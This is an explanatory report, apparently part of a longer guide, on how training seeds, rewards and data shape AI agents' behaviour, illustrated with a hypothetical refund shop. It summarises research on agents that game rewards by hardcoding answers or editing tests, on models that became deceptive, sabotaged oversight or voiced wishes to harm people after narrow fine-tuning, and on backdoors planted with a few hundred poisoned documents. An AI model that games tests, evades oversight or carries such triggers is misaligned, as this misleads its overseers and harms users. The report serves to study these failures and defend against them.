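*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five of the ten runs at each model size. Early in training, all the runs just learned how common each token is, and closely resembled each other. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context and grew apart, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. Runs of the larger models then slowly became more alike again, while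 runs of the smallest hardly did.

The runs agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagreed more on rare tokens after training than before it. An average over ordinary text hides these differences because frequent words make up so much of the text. The words that express an agent's decision are often of the kinds on which the runs agreed less.

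### Abilities that appear in some runs only

An ability can appear in one training run and not in another. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same families of small models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds never learned to continue the sequence. At 160 and 410 million weights, models from all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. The ability appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint could also do most of the task. A model may therefore lack an ability only because it has not yet learned the right attention pattern.

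Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 80 versions of a Qwen model with 500 million weights, each with a different random seed, after replacing its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. The training data mixed news with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The training losses did not show this split and formed a single smooth cluster. A model three times larger scored about 25% or better with every seed.

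The same paper includes a linguistic version of the two refund rules. Small models learned to turn statements like "My unicorn does move" into questions like "Does my unicorn move?". Two rules fit every training example: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. They differ on a sentence like "The unicorn that can sing does move", where the first rule would wrongly move "can". Of 80 six-layer models trained on the same mixture of sentences, most moved the main auxiliary in every such test sentence, and some moved the first auxiliary in every one. Three-layer models mostly applied neither rule consistently.

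### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers refine a pre-trained model in further stages, each with its own randomness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a 2021 finding that a new fine-tuning seed adds more disagreement on individual predictions than a new pre-training seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights three times to reason in Greek. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.4 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or method that they tested, although with only three runs the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. All three versions always reasoned in Greek and at similar length, but the share of replies that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A scaffold that reads this line would therefore fail much more often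 with some versions than with others.

Seeds can affect safety as well. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model, fine-tuned five times on the same data, had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. This was the most extreme case, and random sampling of the replies contributed to the variation.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model learns from its own sampled outputs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that different seeds can lead a model to produce different answers and so receive different rewards. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints of a model with a billion weights. At the earliest checkpoint where this worked, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from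 about 2% to 18% in successful runs. For some early checkpoints, other seeds brought no improvement. The paper's main results include only the runs that worked, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model with three seeds for each of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning. The measure it calls behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithful-reasoning reward. Someone who had run only the second seed would have concluded that rewarding accuracy has the opposite effect to the one seen with the other two.

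### The evidence for stability

Other repeated runs agree closely. Among them are experiments in *DAGent* (2026) and *SD-Search* (2026), which train agents to search for information, in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which concerns programming, and in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which studies how results improve with more computing power:

| Paper | Reinforcement learning runs | Variation between runs |
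|---|---|---|
| *DAGent* | 3 seeds, model with 8 billion weights | Standard deviation below 1.6 points on each of three benchmarks |
| *SD-Search* | 5 seeds | 42.8 ± 0.8% on average, but over 2 points on a set of 125 questions |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 3 seeds, 32 billion weights | 61.7 ± 0.5% on hard problems |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | 3 runs | Within ±0.02 on the estimated final level of performance |

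In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the model with 32 billion weights also varied less than one with 7 billion. Together with the pre-training results, this is good evidence that a competent developer can repeat a training run and get about the same average score, and that larger models tend to vary less.

These figures are much weaker evidence that the resulting models would treat individual customers alike, because almost all of them are averages on benchmarks. The 50 image classifiers also had nearly identical averages on ordinary photographs. The number of runs is also small. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs were outliers, and at that rate three runs would all look normal about half the time. Runs can also show the same general pattern but differ in its strength. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, models trained on text with a political imbalance exaggerated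 it with all three seeds, but the standard deviation of their agreement with one party ranged from 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and training method.

### Replacing one version with the next

Developers train each frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues call training large models with many seeds prohibitively expensive, so they used partly reset and toy models instead. The largest models in van der Wal and colleagues' list of repeated pre-training runs are ten versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Almost nobody measures how different a second run would have been for the models behind most commercial agents. The small-scale results show that such variation exists, but operators cannot infer from them how large it is in a frontier model.

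This matters when a developer claims that a new training method is better than an old one. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds to the usual uncertainty of a comparison:

SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

SE_test is the uncertainty from the limited number of test cases, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. If δ_A and δ_B are both one percentage point, the total uncertainty cannot fall below 1.4 points, however many test cases are used. In simulations based on medical imaging, Sanchez and colleagues therefore found that an apparent gain of about one point was unreliable. Their estimates of δ came from small datasets, and they expect less variation on larger ones.

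The refund shop has an easier question because it buys one model, not a training method. It can test the new weights directly, without knowing whether luck or a better method produced an improvement. But the results apply only to those weights. If the old version treated rude customers correctly, it may have done so by an accident of training that the next version does not share. In the two-weight example, the old model could have weights of (0.7, 0.3) and the new one (0.3, 0.7). They would agree on every polite, punctual customer and every rude, late one, so a regression set drawn from such requests would show no change.

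The shop should therefore add cases that separate features which usually occur together, such as a rude customer on day 10 and a polite one on day 45. It can do the same for message length or the price of the goods. This works only for features that someone at the shop thinks of.

Comparing the two versions on live requests can reveal other differences. Before switching, the shop can give each request to both versions, let only the old one make payments, and ask staff to examine the cases where the two disagree. The shop does not need to know the correct decisions in advance. Disagreement is also a useful sign of unfamiliar input. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. As with a regression set, the shop should first measure how often the old version makes different decisions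 on the same request. If the training of both versions rewarded the same wrong rule, they may make the same wrong decision, which the comparison will not reveal.

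## How training teaches behaviour that nobody specified

Some faults in the refund model would return however often the developer retrained it, because they come from the developer's rewards and examples. A reward can reinforce behaviour the developer did not want. A model can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Training on one narrow task can change behaviour on unrelated tasks, and a model trained on data generated by another model can pick up that model's habits.

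### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output, but developers can often compute only a substitute for what they want. If a developer rewarded the refund agent for five-star ratings, training would push it towards paying invalid claims, because customers also give good ratings for money they are not owed. Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

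Coding agents have many opportunities to learn behaviour that nobody specified because developers often reward them for passing automated tests. Suppose the tests check that a function turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9. A function that squares any number passes, but so does one that contains only those two answers.

A short calculation shows how training can make such cheating common. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The best possible result of training with this penalty gives each output y the probability

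π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of y before training, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and β is set so that exp(1/β) is 1,000. On an easy task, the model solves the problem 30% of the time and cheats 1% of the time before training. After training, it solves the problem 97% of the time and cheats 3% of the time. On a hard task, it solves the problem 0.1% of the time and cheats 1% of the time before training. After training, it solves the problem 8% of the time and cheats 83% of the time. Solving and cheating earn the same reward, so training preserves the ratio between their probabilities.

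In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems and made it easy for them to write the expected answers into their programs or edit the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both engaged in explicit reward hacking, and both, along with Google's Gemini CLI, showed behaviour that the researchers call misaligned. A language model judging the solutions was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking. Adding tests that the agents could not see improved detection only slightly.

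Training can make such exploits much more common. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised their rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. *SpecBench* itself tests agents on much larger programs, of up to 110,000 lines. In those programs, the hacking arises from the program's structure, because the agent builds features in isolation, and not from tampering with tests.

These benchmarks make cheating easier than it may be in ordinary work, so their rates do not measure how often deployed agents cheat. They can also miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) counts a hack only if the agent opens a hidden solution or reads the tests. This avoids false accusations, but its rates are lower bounds because an agent may cheat in other ways.

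### Goals that match only in training

A model can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave an agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the monsters on the way.

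Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developer did not intend. Unlike a reward hacker, the agent then earns a low reward, because the reward still measures what the developer intended.

A low score could also mean that the agent has lost its skills. To tell the two cases apart, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability that a system pursuing some goal would take the agent's path τ, p_agt(τ), with the probability that a system without a goal would take it, p_dev(τ). They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, this method put the probability of having a goal at 99.99% for a program that walked to the goal's old position, and at 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when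 it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so operators cannot use it on a refund agent.

In the training levels, "move right", "go to the wall" and "get the coin" all led to the same reward. To find out which goal the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

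In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a case of underspecification, because the training had never determined whether colour or shape mattered.

More varied training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result, then placed coins throughout the last 20% of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different method, in which an agent learned the correct goal by continuing to train on the new levels without reward information. But a little variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in one corner of a maze, it kept using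 the corner as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

These remedies depend on knowing which features coincide in the training data. The agents were also small networks trained only on their game, whereas a language model can be given an instruction that states the goal. The experiments show that an agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, but they do not show how often current agents do.

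### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

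The often-quoted rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers, like fine-tuning on insecure code, can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Correct answers did not cause broad misalignment, but both kinds of wrong answer did. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways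 to get money.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This too caused broad misalignment, although the model received only a score and had no malicious text to imitate. They suggest that the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour from earlier training.

Their explanation is that a language model learns many characters, or personas, from its pre-training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give bad advice, and these bring other bad behaviour with them. A simplified model describes the probability of a reply as a mixture:

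p(reply) = Σ_k w_k p_k(reply)

Here w_k is the weight of persona k and p_k is the probability that this persona would give the reply. Suppose a helpful persona has a weight of 0.99 and gives dangerous advice 0.1% of the time, while a malicious one has a weight of 0.01 and gives it 50% of the time. Bayes' rule raises the malicious persona's weight to 0.83 after one example of dangerous advice and to above 0.999 after two. This illustrates how narrow examples could favour a broad change of character, although fine-tuning does not perform this calculation.

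Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, and searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad answers. One of them responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models, where amplifying a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

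However, a single feature probably does not explain every case. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the internal changes caused by different training sets. Advice and chat data caused similar changes, but code data caused quite different ones. Removing the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on other data made that model more misaligned. Wang and colleagues also found that different training sets activated different combinations of features. Personas therefore remain a plausible explanation, but an operator could not rely on monitoring only one.

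### Attempts to repeat the result

Emergent misalignment occurs in some models but not others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with two random seeds each. They compared every model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one seed.

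The effect increased with model size (correlation 0.67). But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight open-weight models on 13 training sets, found no clear relationship with size. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends mainly on their largest models, so an experiment without models of that size might not detect it. Training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned. This was partly to be expected, because the test included questions about harm and safety, which the medical examples had directly taught the models to answer badly.

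Misalignment often appeared only after a model had learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs on insecure code, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early would not have done both in any of the runs on medical advice. Customers who fine-tune a closed model may be unable to stop early, but they may be able to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

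Fine-tuning on ordinary-looking data can also cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions on Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. *Position* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences was misaligned in 54 of 918 coherent replies (5.9%), similar to the 4.0% it quotes from an earlier experiment with deliberately harmful code. Errors by the language model that grades the replies can noticeably change rates this low.

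The effect also varies between questions, so an operator that asks a fine-tuned model only a few could happen to choose ones on which it still behaves well. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of this variation in scores from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

Reports that misalignment is easy to reverse also need careful reading. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that only 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to repair a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and protect it against renewed training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and training on bad advice could misalign the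 model again. A developer testing a repair should therefore make sure that the good and bad examples differ only in what they recommend.

If the shop fine-tunes a model on old customer chats, it should check how many contain wrong answers. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared at 75%. These are not safe limits, because the researchers tested only a few mixtures, and one of the persona features became more active with as little as 5% bad data.

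### How the training prompt changes the lesson

Learning to hack rewards on a narrow set of tasks can change a model's behaviour more broadly. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In November 2025, Anthropic reported broader misalignment in models that had learned to cheat during its production training, and found that the framing of the training prompt changed how far the misalignment spread.

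*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack their rewards, but not in models that never learned to hack. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked had misalignment scores close to those of models that never had.

This method is called inoculation prompting. Asking a model for the behaviour one wants to avoid could work because it leaves the model less to learn from the training example. When a model gives the next token in an example a probability of p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Without such a prompt, the model might give the start of a cheating answer a probability of 5%, so the push is 0.95. If the prompt asks for cheating and raises the probability to 90%, the push is only 0.10. Part of what the model does learn is to cheat when asked.

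In a small experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on replies that were both playful and brief, but wanted it to learn only the playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brief replies, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer.

A prompt may still bring out the unwanted behaviour, though. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), examined models trained on insecure code with a prompt that described the assistant as evil. The models behaved normally with ordinary prompts, but "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. An operator could accidentally trigger such behaviour by writing instructions that resemble the training prompt.

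### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it is a cheap way to copy useful skills. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can also pass on traits that do not appear in the data, an effect they named subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with open-weight models. They instruct the teacher to love a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on 10,000 of them, without the instruction about the animal. They then ask the student for its favourite animal. In one of their tests with wolves, the share of the student's answers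 containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the two had started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise their theoretical argument for this condition. In a simple version, both models start with weights θ₀, and a small change εΔ gives the teacher its trait. The matrix J describes how the model's outputs on the training text respond to each weight, so the teacher's outputs shift by about εJΔ. If the student takes a small step of size η to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

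Δ_student = ηε JᵀJΔ

and therefore

Δ · Δ_student = ηε ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Because this product cannot be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The guarantee does not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different. The argument applies only to small steps, and it does not rule out an effect close to zero.

Later experiments disagree about whether shared starting weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in both directions and concluded that no transfer occurred. Tang and colleagues ran many more combinations with small models and did find transfer, although it was much weaker. They counted the students that named the animal with a higher probability than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference:

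| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference.

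Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their width (the rank) and α scales the addition. In the researchers' tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of replies did so in only 12.9% without the prompt it had seen in training. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its weights, so LoRA is not essential in every model, though the effect is clearly fragile.

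It is also unclear what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in the original experiments, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues instead replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, so much of the signal there is a preference for certain numbers, but it kept only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

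Students can pick up more complicated things than a fondness for wolves. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned an arbitrary mathematical function from 50,000 examples. Its student, trained on unrelated data, reproduced 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. Removing suspicious words from training data would not prevent this kind of transfer. If the shop fine-tunes a model on example conversations that the same model generated, it creates the conditions in which transfer is most likely.

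### How far written specifications reach

Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe the behaviour that developers want. They can affect a model's weights only through training, for instance if the developer trains the model on their text, or uses them to produce example replies or to instruct the people or models that grade outputs.

Each of these steps can change the meaning of an instruction. If a document tells the agent to treat customers fairly, a grader has to decide whether a particular refusal was fair, and training then rewards whatever the grader approves. Training on example replies can also leave some of the agent's behaviour unspecified.

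In *Shallow Beliefs*, researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under hostile questioning. It still became broadly misaligned as a result of reward hacking. A prompt with a similar message, given during the hacking itself, did prevent the misalignment. Operators should therefore not take a model's ability to recite its developer's rules as evidence that it will follow them.

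Researchers can measure compliance by turning each rule into test requests and having a language model judge the replies. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for several developers, using each company's own model to judge that model's replies against the company's own document. Compliance differed by nearly 20% between developers. Averaging verdicts from three companies' models gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the models scored their own replies too generously.

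*BMMS* (2026) tested models under pressure to break the hard constraints, or strictest rules, in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-4o violated them in 41.5% of cases and the newer GPT-5.5 in 31.7%. Two models from other developers complied better with OpenAI's rules, violating them in 22.0% and 23.2% of cases. GPT-4o came out sixteen months before the tested version of the Model Spec, so it could not have learned from that text, but GPT-5.5 came out after it.

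These rates are much worse than the scores in the mid-to-high 80s from OpenAI's own compliance tests, but the tests are not comparable, because *BMMS* applied deliberate pressure and counted only hard constraints. The two documents are also hard to compare. Every model in *BMMS*, including models from companies that had written neither document, did better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, so the constitution's rules may be easier to follow in these tests. The useful figure for the shop is how often its agent breaks the refund policy when customers press it to, and no developer's document contains that figure.

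## What can be known and controlled about an agent's data

An agent's behaviour depends on the data it was trained on and the text it receives while it works. If the shop could examine all of this, it might find the examples that led its agent to favour polite customers. But several organisations hold the data, and the shop can access only a small part of it.

### Five layers of data

The largest part of an agent's data is the pre-training text, such as web pages, books and program code. The developer then fine-tunes the model on example replies and trains it on reinforcement learning tasks, each with a grader that sets the reward. Any of these stages can include synthetic data, which other models generate. An operator may fine-tune the model again on its own records. The scaffold also supplies documents, tool results and stored notes with each request, which affect what the agent does without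 changing its weights.

For a closed model on the developer's servers, access usually looks like this:

| Layer | Who holds it | Who may inspect it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Developer, though much of it is also on the public web | Developer's staff | Developer, before a training run; website owners and editors, before the developer collects it |
| Developer's fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning tasks | Developer and its contractors | Developer's staff | Developer and its contractors |
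| Synthetic data from other models | Developer that trains on it | That developer, which may know little about the model that generated it | That developer |
| Operator's fine-tuning data | Operator, and the provider that runs the fine-tuning | Operator, and the provider as far as the contract allows | Operator |
| Documents, tool results and memory in use | Operator and outside sources | Operator; the provider sees what reaches the model | Operator, outside sources and the agent itself |

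The shop can inspect only the last two layers, and other people write much of the text in them. Customers write half of every chat, and a courier's website supplies the delivery dates. Text from strangers can also include instructions to the agent, and the software around the model has to limit their effect.

### Why the developer cannot read it all

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can inspect it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching this data, which runs to trillions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 25,000 years to read one trillion tokens, which is roughly 750 billion words.

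Developers therefore rely on programs to filter the text. Suppose a collection holds a billion documents, 100,000 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the others would leave 1,000 dangerous documents in the data and discard about a million harmless ones. A stricter setting would miss fewer dangerous documents but discard more harmless ones.

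A filter also catches only the kinds of text its designers thought of. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) notes that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train one of the first popular image generators. The public knows this only because outsiders could examine the dataset.

Some problems do not lie in any single document. In the refund examples where only the punctual customers were polite, every record was correct, and a reviewer checking them one by one would have approved them all. The number sequences in the experiments on subliminal learning looked just as harmless.

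### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means adding or altering training text to change what a model learns. A poisoned model may contain a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Earlier research on pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker must supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The models normally trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest had more than 20 times as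 much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while no attack with 100 documents succeeded. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If success had depended on that percentage, an attack that needed 250 documents against the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 against the largest.

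The same pattern held for other behaviours and stages of training. Souly and colleagues taught a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

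Without the trigger, the fine-tuned models behaved normally and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models without a backdoor. So the shop's regression set would reveal a backdoor only if one of its cases included the trigger. Filtering the training text may not be enough either. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in that text.

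The necessary number of examples lies somewhere between 100 and 250 for these models, but the three quantities tested are too far apart to show whether it varies with model size within that range. The researchers tested only simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an agent, need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

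Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger models are trained on more data, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same few documents. This is a reasonable inference for models with up to 13 billion weights. The experiments show that a developer cannot dismiss a few hundred documents just because they are a tiny share of the data, but they do not show how many would compromise a frontier model, which is much larger and goes through far more training after pretraining.

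### Searching the training data for an agent's words

When an agent makes a strange claim, an investigator might want to find the document it came from. For models with open training data, OLMoTrace looks for exact matches between the model's output and that data. It uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data in the alphabetical order of the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, a program can halve the search range at each step, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps.

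*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a tool that matches a model's output to its training data. The tool splits the output into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest sequence that also occurs in the training data. It then adjusts matches that would cut a word in two and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. For a reply about the singer Celine Dion, the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

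An exact match proves that the matched words are in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the document on the screen, because other documents may contain the same fact in other words. A missing match proves even less, since a small change in wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's.

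Matches are also rare in the model's decision, which is the part of the output that an operator most wants to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the moral judgements of an OLMo model with 32 billion weights. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, which may account for much of this gap. But even a match for the word "refuse" would not help to explain a decision, because the word occurs in countless documents. The refund shop cannot use the method on a closed model, although it can search its own fine-tuning data in the same way.

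### Estimating the effect of one document

Finding a document does not establish what it did to the model. Influence functions estimate how the weights would differ if the developer had left one training example out:

θ_new − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇ℓ(z) lists the slopes of the loss on example z alone. H is a table of second slopes, which describe how the slopes of the average loss change as the weights change. To estimate the effect on a particular output z′, one multiplies by the slopes of the loss on that output:

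change in ℓ(z′) ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

If the result is positive, the output would have been less probable without the example, so the example helped to produce it.

We can test the formula on a model with one weight. Suppose the shop predicts the size of a typical refund, θ, by minimising the average of ½(θ − x)² over ten past refunds, x. The refunds average $80, so θ is $80. One refund was $180, which gives a slope of 80 − 180 = −100. H is 1. The formula therefore predicts that leaving out that refund would change θ by −100/10, to $70. The other nine actually average $68.89, so the estimate is close but not exact.

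The approximation is much less reliable for a language model. With a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to simplify it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights. In the two-weight refund model, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, so no single set is best and H has no inverse. Researchers can add a small number to H's diagonal to make the calculation possible, but the answer then depends partly on the number they chose.

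Examining documents one at a time can also miss a joint effect. Removing either of that model's two training cases changes nothing, because the other has exactly the same effect, but removing both would leave the model at its random starting weights.

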